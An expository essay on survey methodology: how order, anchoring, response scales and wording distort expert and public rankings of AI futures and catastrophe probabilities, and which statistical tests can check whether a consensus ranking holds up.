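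Expertise might also change the direction of an order effect instead of its size. Brookes and colleagues cite a theory that people with moderate knowledge try to be consistent with their earlier answers, while people with a lot of knowledge emphasise differences. That fits the results for patients and for professionals as a whole, but not for nurses, who know the subject well yet rated the two kinds of item more similarly when they could compare them. However, there were only 17 nurses. If the theory is right, experts and the public could show opposite order effects that cancel out when an organiser pools their ratings.

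It is safest to assume that order affects AI researchers less than it affects the public when they rank futures by capability alone, and that this difference shrinks as the scenarios cover more outside the researchers' field.

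## How numbers, scales and examples in a question change the answers

Even if an organiser balances the order of the scenarios, how the question is written can still change the answers. A number or example in the question may pull answers towards it, which is called anchoring. The response scale may not let panelists report what they believe, as when someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 1 in 50,000 chance must answer in whole percentages. A small change of wording may also change which event the question is about, and therefore which answer is correct. People often call all three framing effects, but they affect a ranking in different ways.

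### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman made anchoring famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65. The two meaningless numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, or 36 per cent of that gap. This share, the anchoring index, is 0 if people ignore the number and 100 per cent if they copy it. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

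Tversky and Kahneman attributed this effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number they are given, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting number themselves. When students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, their median answer was 512, but when the same numbers ran from 8 down to 1, it was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there.

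Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). To decide whether a number could be right, people look for facts that fit it, and they still have those facts in mind when they make their own estimate. A panelist asked whether Take-Off has a 50 per cent chance would think of reasons for rapid progress, whereas one asked about a 5 per cent chance would think of obstacles. This account is less secure than it once seemed, because Harris and colleagues (2019) repeatedly failed to reproduce one of its key results.

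The explanations suggest different remedies. If panelists stop adjusting too soon, making them think for longer should help. If their recall is selective, longer thought may only produce more reasons on the same side, and asking them why the number might be wrong would be better.

Anchoring has held up well in replications, at least when the numbers are informative. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects were larger than in the original study, and the groups' answers differed by more than one standard deviation. But participants had good reason to use these numbers. For example, the researchers told some people that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet and others that it is lower than 45,500 feet, and both statements are true. Numbers that are obviously random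 have less reliable effects. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine for a random price, and found that this price did not affect how much they later wanted for it.

Most numbers that AI panelists see are informative. They include earlier forecasts, the panel's median between Delphi rounds, and the abilities listed in a scenario. Those listed abilities are why Bouchard objected that LEAP's slow scenario might act as an anchor. Someone who learns that the average expert expects slow progress to get 30 per cent of the votes can reasonably move towards that figure, but the organiser can't tell from her answer how much of the movement was learning and how much was anchoring.

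### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a tournament held from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Alongside the tournament, the institute put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. It later asked people from the same sample again, with the questions in a different form.

In the first survey, they gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In the second, they first read ten examples of known odds. A coin lands on tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills 1 person in 300,000, and 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians were:

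| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |

Only the public answered in both percentages and odds. The superforecasters' median estimates were 1 per cent for extinction from any cause and 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI, and the experts' were 6 and 3 per cent. The public's percentages were between those of the two groups, but its odds were by far the lowest estimates of the three.

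This result does not show how much of the change was due to anchoring, because the second survey differed from the first in at least two ways. It asked for odds instead of a percentage, which made very small chances easier to write, and people had just read about several very unlikely events. Those examples may have anchored their answers, but they may also have taught people what a small probability looks like. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the odds format, the institute would have had to give some people the examples and still ask for a percentage, and ask others for odds without any examples.

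It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. People may write "five per cent" to mean "unlikely, but possible". The median answer in odds implies that extinction caused by AI is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president, but few people probably had that comparison in mind before they read the examples. Most respondents probably had no settled probability before they were asked.

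#### Whether AI researchers would do the same

In the surveys of AI researchers run by the research project AI Impacts, the median answer to questions about extinction or a similar disaster has been 5 or 10 per cent. Critics suspect that many of these researchers mean something far smaller. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 per cent and who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She added that many researchers gave 10 per cent or more, and that it would be strange if all those answers stood for tiny chances too. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had more opportunity to notice if their numbers were too high, but their answers were similar to those of other researchers or slightly higher. Grace knew of only one observation of the odds effect,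 and doubted that answers in odds would be more reliable.

Her first argument is good evidence against rounding, but it does not rule out anchoring, because it assumes that the researcher already has a real estimate of 0.0001 per cent. Someone without an estimate might settle on 5 per cent after thinking about ordinary percentages and on 1 in 100,000 after thinking about lightning. The argument from prior thought is stronger, though people who expect a disaster are also more likely to have thought about one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that a similar effect might apply to its respondents to some degree, but that expertise and training with numbers should reduce it. Even an effect a thousand times weaker than among the public would turn 5 per cent into less than 0.01 per cent.

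#### What a response scale can do

A scale can distort answers even if the question contains no examples. Suppose a panelist thinks one catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance and another a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the scale allows only whole percentages, she has to answer 0 or 1 for both, so her answers can't show that she considers the first ten times as likely. Even when people can type any number, many prefer round ones, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent after a small change in opinion.

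The categories on a scale can also act as anchors. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched each day. Only 16 per cent reported more than two and a half hours when most categories were below that amount, compared with 38 per cent when most were above it. Respondents seem to have assumed that the middle of the scale was normal. A scale for the probability of an AI catastrophe that runs from "below 0.001 per cent" to "above 1 per cent" suggests a different normal answer from one that runs from 0 to 100.

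Such effects are hard to see by comparing published surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event at Harvard University that offered ranges of probabilities instead of a blank field. Before the event, the median answer about extinction or severe disempowerment was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas the median AI researcher in 2023 had said 5 per cent. The response scale may have contributed to the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event about this risk, the question included an extra phrase, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys.

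### Asking for a year or for a probability

An organiser can find out when someone expects an event by naming a year and asking for the probability that it will have happened by then, or by naming a probability and asking for the year. Both questions are about the same probability distribution, so a researcher who names 2050 as the year by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening should answer 50 per cent when asked about 2050.

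*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The survey asked some of them for the year by which AI would reach a milestone with a given probability, and others for the probability that it would do so by a given year. The two groups' answers differed on every forecasting question, and those who named a year expected AI earlier. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* describes the same pattern among people recruited from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

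The gap has been large in every round since. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed answers from 296 researchers, mostly collected in late 2019, about when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The time until a 50 per cent chance of this was 57 per cent shorter among researchers who named the year than among those who answered the other form of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the two forms produced estimates of 17 and 34 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

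The unprocessed answers from 2023 show the contradiction most clearly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the medians for each form. A dash means that none of those medians gives a chance for that number of years:

| Years from 2023 | Chance, if researchers named the probability | Chance, if researchers named the year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 10% |
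| 10 | 10% | – |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | – |
| 50 | – | 90% |

One group put the chance that machines could do every task by 2043 at 30 per cent, and the other put it at 50 per cent. The researchers had randomly assigned people to the two forms of the question, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, or why the answers differ. The three numbers in each question may anchor the answers. Asking about the next 10, 20 and 40 years may lead people to think in decades. Asking when the chance will reach 90 per cent may lead them to assume that the event will eventually happen, and someone who thinks it may never happen has no good way to answer. AI Impacts averages the two forms, which is reasonable if one cannot choose between them, but there is no particular reason to think the average is correct.

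#### A survey in which the gap disappeared

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They used both forms to ask when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the forms (p = 0.88).

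The medians still look different for the distant future. Members of the public who named the probability gave a 60 per cent chance by 2100, while those who named the year expected a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who named the year could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes that cannot consistently name a year for a 90 per cent chance, because they give only a 75 per cent chance that it will ever happen.

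The gap therefore varies by topic, so an organiser cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. It was large for human-level AI in 2016, 2019 and 2023, but researchers could not detect it for subjective experience, at least in the middle of the curve.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asks about human-level AI in two wordings. Some researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not about what companies will adopt. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance:

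| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

It is odd that the date for all occupations is later than the date for all tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap between the two dates is also much larger than the changes between surveys. Even in the year before the 2023 survey, when ChatGPT was launched, the date for all tasks moved by only 13 years.

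Two or all three of the kinds of effect mentioned at the start may be involved. Before answering about all occupations, researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Many named jobs in computing, mathematics or science. These examples may have anchored them to late dates. The wording also changed the question, since only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may have read other differences into it too. For instance, they may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or considered when employers would actually replace people, despite the instructions.

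Other changes of wording have had less effect than they should. In 2016, the definition required machines to do every task. The main survey of 2019 used a much easier definition, which required them to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Yet when Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the forecast dates were 2058 and 2060. Researchers may have come to expect slower progress between the surveys, which would hide the effect of the easier definition. They may also have answered a vaguer question, such as "when will AI be as good as people?", in both years.

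Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. He recommends combining the two sets of answers, which with his other choices gives a 50 per cent chance by 2073. This prevents writers from picking the date they like, but if respondents thought the questions were about different events, 2073 isn't a forecast of either one. Publishing both dates in the same sentence would avoid this problem.

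These dates reflect what researchers believed in 2023, and expectations have changed since. AI Impacts has published a further round from 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

#### A narrower question with a higher answer

The questions about extinction show a smaller effect of the same kind. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2. Another 661 researchers gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. This is only one way AI advances could cause it, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, but the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4. With groups this large, chance is unlikely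 to explain the difference in means, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction.

Naming a cause probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the invasion of Poland. An organiser who names a cause in only some scenarios may therefore raise the probabilities panellists give to those scenarios alone.

### When a shift changes the ranking

An anchor or a scale can change panelists' answers without changing how they rank the scenarios. If it affects every scenario in the same way, so that a scenario the panelist privately rates higher still gets a higher answer, the panelist's ranking stays the same however wrong the numbers are. The ranking can reverse if the effect differs between scenarios.

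Suppose a panelist estimates the probability of three scenarios in separate questions. In one version of the survey, the instructions mention 30 per cent as an example of an answer, and she moves halfway towards it every time. In another, the instructions contain no number, but the description of Take-Off quotes a company director who gives it a 50 per cent chance, and she moves a fifth of the way towards that figure for Take-Off alone:

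| Scenario | Own view | 30% in the instructions | 50% in the description of Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 40% | 35% | 40% |
| Open Frontier | 25% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Take-Off | 20% | 25% | 26% |

The number in the instructions changes all three answers by up to 5 points but leaves their order the same. The number in the description changes only one answer, by a similar amount (6 points), but this puts Take-Off ahead of Open Frontier.

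The odds experiment produced something close to a common shift. The public's answers fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. The ratio between them hardly changed, with the first 2.5 times as likely as the second in one survey and twice as likely in the other. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction caused by AI, because it includes it, so the order of these two was already determined. If the ratios between other risks were as stable, a ranking of catastrophes by likelihood could be fairly trustworthy even when the probabilities themselves are not.

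The AI Impacts surveys show how a shift that affects some events more than others can change a ranking. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but the job of an AI researcher only in 124 years. A ranking by date would therefore put all tasks before AI research, even though all tasks include AI research. Asking for a year instead of a probability also moved some events more than others. In the 2023 medians, it shortened the time until a 10 per cent chance of automating all tasks from 10 years to 5, and the equivalent time for all occupations from 50 years to 40. All tasks came first either way because the two events were so far apart, but events with closer dates could have changed places.

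#### Common shifts that still matter

Even when an anchor pulls all answers in the same direction, towards one number, it can change the consensus ranking if it affects some panelists more than others. Suppose one panelist gives Take-Off 60 per cent and Slow Burn 10, and another gives them 10 and 50. The means are 35 and 30, so Take-Off ranks first. If the first panelist moves halfway towards an anchor of 30 per cent and the second ignores it, the first now answers 45 and 20, and the means become 27.5 and 35. Slow Burn now ranks first, although neither panelist has changed their mind about which scenario is more likely, because the anchor narrowed the gap between the first panelist's answers and so reduced their influence on the ranking. Methods that use only each panelist's order, such as the Borda count, would give the same result with or without the anchor.

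An anchor also narrows the gaps between scenarios. In the table above, the number in the instructions reduced Open Frontier's lead over Take-Off from 5 points to 2.5. If panelists' answers also vary at random, that variation is more likely to reverse the order when the gap is smaller.

The level of the probabilities matters most when an organiser combines them with severity. Governments often want to rank futures by expected harm, which is each one's probability multiplied by its severity. Suppose a panel gives mass unemployment a 40 per cent chance and a harm of 10, and human extinction a 2 per cent chance and a harm of 1,000. The expected harms are 4 and 20, so extinction ranks first. If the panel answers in odds after reading about lightning and presidents, and extinction falls to 1 in 30 million, its expected harm falls to about 0.00003. Unemployment would then rank first even if its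 own probability fell a thousandfold. A ranking by likelihood alone would not change, because unemployment is more likely than extinction in both cases.

An organiser should be more careful about the response format when the list of scenarios mixes ordinary futures with very unlikely disasters. A probability of 40 per cent is just as easy to write as "2 in 5", but "1 in 100,000" is easier to write than "0.001 per cent". Changing the scale can therefore shift estimates for the disasters a lot while barely affecting the rest.

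## How to test whether a consensus survives a different presentation

What a change of presentation can do to a ranking is easiest to see in a panel where order affects only some people.

### When a fifth of the panel picks the first scenario

Suppose 40 per cent of panelists consider moderate progress most likely, 35 per cent slow progress and 25 per cent rapid progress. A fifth of the people in each camp don't read the list and choose whatever is at the top. The survey result then depends on the order:

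| | Moderate | Slow | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| True first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Survey with slow at the top | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Survey with moderate at the top | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Survey with rapid at the top | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Survey in random order | 38.7% | 34.7% | 26.7% |

When slow progress is at the top of the list, it gets 28 points from careful panelists (80 per cent of 35) and 20 from careless ones. Every scenario wins when it is at the top, even rapid progress, which only a quarter of the panel believes in.

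If each panelist sees a random order, the careless votes spread evenly and each scenario gets a third of them, or 6.7 points. The ranking is now correct, but the gaps are too small. Moderate leads slow by 4 points instead of 5. If c is the careless share and n the number of scenarios, the organiser can undo this with

true share = (observed share − c/n) / (1 − c)

For moderate progress, the calculation is (38.7 − 6.7) / 0.8 = 40 per cent. The same calculation gives 35 per cent for slow progress and 25 per cent for rapid progress.

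This correction treats every scenario alike, so it widens the gaps but cannot change the ranking. An organiser who wrongly put the careless share at 40 per cent would get 42.2, 35.6 and 22.2, and the ranking would still be right. Randomising the order of presentation therefore matters more than estimating the careless share precisely.

The correction recovers only the careful panelists' opinions. In the example, the careless fifth hold the same mix of views as everyone else. If the careless panelists all believed in rapid progress instead, the panel's true first choices would be 32 per cent moderate, 28 per cent slow and 40 per cent rapid, and no one could tell from the survey.

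### Estimating the careless share

An organiser can estimate how many people answer carelessly by adding a question with a known answer. In *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, the political scientists Atsusaka and Kim asked about 1,080 Americans to rank their household, neighbourhood, city and state from smallest to largest. The items appeared in random order, and 69.7 per cent of respondents ranked them correctly.

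Some careless people get the right answer by luck. Four items have 24 possible orders, so the chance of this is 1 in 24. If everyone who pays attention answers correctly, the careful share is

(0.697 − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24) = 0.684

and the careless share is 31.6 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the check. Atsusaka and Kim compared six:

| Check | Estimated careless share |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary attention checks early in the survey | 14% and 15% |
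| Ranking four communities by size | 32% |
| Answering the main ranking question again | 34% |
| Ranking four items in an order the question states | 49% |
| Ranking four items alphabetically | 58% |

They suspect that many people took the last two for trick questions and chose not to answer properly. Attention also varies within a survey, and only about a third of those who failed one of the ordinary attention checks failed the other. Deleting everyone who failed a check therefore removes some careful answers to the main question and keeps many careless ones. In this survey, doing so barely changed the results.

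Atsusaka and Kim recommend a check question that resembles the main one in topic and length and comes right before or after it. They prefer one that is slightly too easy, because it underestimates carelessness and so corrects too little rather than too much. For a panel on AI, the organiser could ask people to order the scenarios by how capable AI is in each, since the descriptions determine the correct order. Names like "slow" and "rapid" would have to be replaced with neutral labels. Experts may need less correction than the public, as people with postgraduate degrees failed the question about communities much less often than people without a college education.

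It is reasonable to assume that careless people favour the top of the list. When Atsusaka and Kim gave 540 people three blank lines to rank by importance, 67.8 per cent numbered them 1, 2, 3 from top to bottom. If the order is random, an organiser can count how many people return exactly the order they saw, which tests for this habit without a check question. With five scenarios, only 1 person in 120 should do so by coincidence. Four or more such answers in a panel of 60 would be a warning sign, because chance would produce that many in fewer than 1 in 500 panels.

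*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) reports a survey about two elections in Alaska. Depending on the election, 31 or 37 per cent of respondents marked the same pattern on the page in two separate questions, although at most 3 per cent of them saw the candidates in the same order both times.

### Choosing which orders to show

The simplest design shows each panelist the scenarios in a random order. Three scenarios have 6 possible orders and five have 120, and an online survey can easily handle either. However, the orders balance out only on average. In a panel of 60 with five scenarios, each scenario would ideally come first 12 times, but one could easily come first 6 times and another 18.

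Small panels do better with counterbalancing, in which the organiser picks a few orders so that each scenario appears equally often in each position. This is usually done with a Latin square, a grid in which every scenario appears once in each row and once in each column. Alaska's ballots form a Latin square because, as in California, the top name moves to the bottom from one district to the next. With four candidates, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC.

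Rotation has a weakness, which is that B comes directly after A in three of those four orders. If B seems mild after A, rotating the list won't remove the contrast. A better square also balances the neighbours. Here is one for the four futures that CFR asked foreign policy experts to rank:

| Version | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance | Regulated Bipolarity |
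| 2 | Fragmented Multipolarity | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony | Inclusive Governance |
| 3 | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| 4 | Inclusive Governance | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Each scenario comes directly after each of the others exactly once. For five scenarios, the same balance takes ten versions. The organiser should draw lots within each profession to decide who gets which version, so that the economists don't happen to get mostly one order and the computer scientists another.

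#### Reversing a graded list

Slow, moderate and rapid progress have a natural order, and listing them out of order, such as moderate, rapid, slow, may confuse people. An alternative is to show half the panel the list from slow to rapid and the other half the reverse.

Reversing the order for half the panel reveals an order effect well but does not remove it. In the example with careless panelists, slow progress gets 48 per cent when it is listed first and 28 per cent when it is listed last. Rapid progress gets 40 per cent when listed first and 20 per cent when listed last, and moderate progress gets 32 per cent in both halves. Averaging the halves gives slow 38 per cent, moderate 32 and rapid 30. Slow progress wins even though more panelists believe in moderate progress, because moderate is never listed first and so gets none of the careless votes.

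Slow gains 20 points when it moves to the top of the list, so the organiser can infer that the careless share is 20 per cent. In the pooled result, those 20 points are split equally between slow and rapid, the scenarios at the two ends of the list. Subtracting 10 points from slow and from rapid, leaving moderate unchanged, and then dividing all three figures by 0.8 gives the true 35, 25 and 40 per cent.

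Reversing the list exposes careless panelists only if they always choose the top item. If some choose the middle item because it looks safe, reversal won't expose them, since moderate progress stays in the middle. To detect them, the organiser has to show some panelists a shuffled or extended list.

### Changing the wording and asking again

To test wording, the organiser gives a random half of the panel a different version of the text, for example one that labels the scenarios with letters instead of names such as Take-Off. The versions should differ in only one respect. Otherwise the organiser can't tell which change mattered, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of percentages and odds.

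An organiser can test order and wording together without doubling the size of the panel. With two orders and two wordings, the organiser divides the panel into four equal groups, one for each combination, and uses the whole panel to compare the orders and again to compare the wordings. Finding out whether the order effect is stronger under one wording than the other takes about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

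The organiser can also ask the same people twice, with the scenarios in a different order the second time. This needs fewer panelists because each person's second answer is compared with their own first one. But panelists may remember their first answers or read news in between. People also change their answers for no visible reason. When Atsusaka and Kim asked people to rank four identities by importance, then repeated the question after a few unrelated ones, about a third gave a different ranking.

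A control group separates the effect of a new order from the changes people make whenever they rank the scenarios again. Half the panel sees the original order again and the other half sees a new one. If 34 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second change their ranking, the new order accounts for about 11 percentage points of the change. In a Delphi study, where people already answer repeatedly, the organiser could do this between rounds with almost no extra work.

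### Comparing rankings from different orders

Before testing, the organiser has to decide what counts as a change in the ranking. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (Atsusaka, 2022) proposes two measures. One is the difference in a scenario's average rank between the two presentations. The other is the difference in the share of people who rank one scenario above another. If 55 per cent put slow above moderate when slow is at the top of the list, and 45 per cent do so when it is at the bottom, the second measure is 10 percentage points. This measure is particularly useful for a consensus ranking because it shows when the majority preference has reversed.

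#### A permutation test

A permutation test shows whether chance alone could explain the difference between two groups. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the groups, such as the gap in slow progress's average place.
2. Put all the panelists' rankings in one pile and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Calculate the difference again, and repeat the shuffle many times.
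4. Count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. This proportion is the p-value.

Suppose four panelists who saw the slow-progress scenario first rank it 1, 1, 1 and 2, and four who saw it last rank it 2, 2, 3 and 3. The average ranks are 1.25 and 2.5. There are 70 ways to divide the eight panelists into two groups of four, and 6 of them produce a gap at least this large. The p-value is 6/70, or about 0.09, so even a gap this large would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

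To test the whole ranking at once, the organiser can square the gap for each scenario and add up the squares. Whatever the measure, the shuffle should move each panelist's complete ranking. A ranking of five scenarios contains ten pairwise comparisons, but treating them as ten separate answers would exaggerate the evidence, because they all come from one person. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) shuffles complete rankings and proves that this keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, even when people rank only some of the items.

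In a Delphi study, the cleanest test uses the first round, before feedback makes the answers depend on one another.

#### A model with a term for position

The Plackett-Luce model, which gives each scenario a worth, can include the effect of position. Suppose being at the top of the list multiplies a scenario's worth by b. When slow is at the top, the probability that a panelist picks it as most likely is

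P(slow) = b × α(slow) / [b × α(slow) + α(moderate) + α(rapid)]

Suppose the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios have worths of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, and being shown first multiplies a scenario's worth by b = 1.5. If slow is shown first, it gets 44.7 per cent of first choices, moderate gets 34.0 and rapid gets 21.3. If b is 1, position has no effect. Software can estimate b together with the worths, then rank the scenarios by worth alone, which removes the advantage of being first.

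The estimate requires panelists to have seen the scenarios in different orders. If everyone saw slow first, a high share for slow could come from a high worth or a high b, and no analysis can separate the two.

A less demanding check, available in the program by Turner and colleagues, splits the panel by the order shown and tests whether the scenarios' estimated worths clearly differ between the groups. An organiser who wants to avoid models that estimate worths can run an ordinary regression of each scenario's rank on its position in the list, as Atsusaka did with candidates.

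#### Bootstrap intervals for ranks

A ranking can also change if a few different people answer. To measure this, the organiser draws a new panel at random from the real one, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the ranking. Repeating this thousands of times, which is called bootstrapping, shows how often each scenario comes first.

If 24 people in a panel of 60 choose moderate, 21 slow and 15 rapid, moderate comes first on its own in only about 63 per cent of panels redrawn by bootstrap. With 600 people and the same percentages, it comes first in about 92 per cent. A report on the smaller panel should therefore say that moderate ranks first or second, and perhaps third. The bootstrap can itself be unreliable in small panels, and *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops intervals for ranks that remain valid there.

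The bootstrap cannot detect order effects. If all 600 people had seen slow progress at the top and a fifth had chosen it carelessly, slow would wrongly lead by 48 per cent to 32. It would still come first in virtually every redrawn panel, and the interval would be narrow.

#### Other lists and other rules

An organiser can test a consensus by removing a scenario and recounting. In the earlier example of 100 panelists, the moderate scenario had the fewest first choices. If the organiser deletes the rapid scenario from everyone's ranking, the moderate scenario has the most, although nobody has changed their mind.

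Such a recount assumes that people would rank the remaining scenarios the same way if they had never seen the deleted one. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) explains that the Plackett-Luce model makes the same assumption, so fitting the model cannot test it. The organiser has to show the shorter list to a random half of the panel. The same design can test the effect of splitting a scenario. One half gives a probability for rapid progress, and the other gives separate probabilities for a controlled and an uncontrolled version. If those two add up to much more than the first half's figure, splitting the scenario has raised the probability.

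Once panelists have ranked every scenario, the organiser can recalculate the ranking under several rules, such as first choices, the Borda count and the Kemeny method, without collecting more answers. Two presentation orders and three rules produce six rankings. If Take-Off is below Slow Burn in all six, that result is fairly secure. Pairs that switch places are better reported as tied. The organiser should still name the main rule before seeing any answers. Atsusaka warns that ranking data allow so many analyses that researchers can easily choose one arbitrarily.

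### How many panelists a test needs

The size of the panel determines how small an order effect a test can detect. The table is based on a scenario that gets 40 per cent of first choices in one of two orders. It shows how many people must see each order for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given difference between them, with the conventional 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

| Share in the other order | Difference | People per order |
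|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25 points | 60 |
| 54% | 14 points | 200 |
| 50% | 10 points | 390 |
| 45% | 5 points | 1,530 |
| 42% | 2 points | 9,500 |

Most expert panels are near the top of this table. If LEAP divided its 339 experts between two orders, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. In the example with careless panelists, the slow-progress scenario gained 20 points from being listed first, and a panel with 60 people per order would miss that effect more than a third of the time.

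The size of an order effect is hard to predict when planning a test. The effect averaged about 2 points in the Gallup telephone surveys, but a study of the 2014 Texas primaries, quoted in *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), found that moving from last to first on the ballot raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly 10 points in contests that voters knew little about. A test with 60 people per order would usually miss an effect of either size.

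Asking panelists for probabilities instead of a single choice makes it possible to detect order effects with a smaller panel. If the answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 63 people per presentation order are enough to detect a 10-point shift in the mean, compared with 390 for a 10-point shift in the share who choose a scenario first.

Researchers often read too much into a test that finds no significant effect. In his survey experiments, Atsusaka estimated 264 effects of position on individual candidates. About 91 per cent were not statistically significant, and he concluded that a candidate's position hardly affected respondents. But 200 of the estimates came from 258 people judging ten candidates for mayor of Oakland. With only about 26 people seeing each candidate in each position, the tests could have missed large effects.

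#### Showing that order does not matter

To claim that a ranking is robust, an organiser needs an equivalence test. The organiser assumes at the start that order has an effect large enough to matter, and has to show that it doesn't. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that order has no effect, and the organiser looks for evidence against it.

Before the survey, the organiser chooses a margin, such as 10 points in either direction. Afterwards, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two orders. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the results count as equivalent. Suppose moderate progress gets 40 per cent in one order and 42 in the other, with 60 people in each. The difference is far from significant, but the interval runs from about −13 to +17 points, so the survey doesn't establish whether order matters.

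Even if order has no effect, the organiser needs about 410 people per order for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the two orders give results within 10 percentage points of each other, and about 1,640 for 5 points. The margin should depend on how close the scenarios are. If the moderate scenario leads the slow one by 40 per cent to 35, it loses that lead once 2.5 points move from one to the other. Ruling out an effect of that size takes about 6,600 people per order, which no expert panel on AI can supply, so it is more honest to report two scenarios this close as a tie.

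*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes shuffling the answer options in the American law school admission test when giving it to AI models. On an official test of 77 questions, the shuffling made no significant difference to any model, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 1,037 questions, three large models, including GPT-5, passed equivalence tests with a margin of 2 percentage points. Small models also kept roughly the same average score, but 25 to 30 per cent of their individual answers changed, with gains and losses cancelling out. Similarly, a stable consensus ranking from a human panel could hide changes in its members' rankings, which can be detected by asking the same people twice.

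### Rehearsing with simulated panelists

Experts are scarce, so an organiser may want to try out different presentation orders on simulated experts first. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Andrew and Alan Ross had a single language model play five experts who set out possible futures for Germany's energy system. The same model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, who narrowed the results to four pathways and chose one.

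Ross and Ross suggest using such panels as a "wind tunnel" to see how the choice changes when different groups take part. Testing the effect of order would be just as easy, since a computer could run the workshop in all 24 orders of the four pathways, but they report no such test and no comparison with a human panel. Their stakeholders' agreement means little, because they were required to reach a consensus and the instructions favoured pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050.
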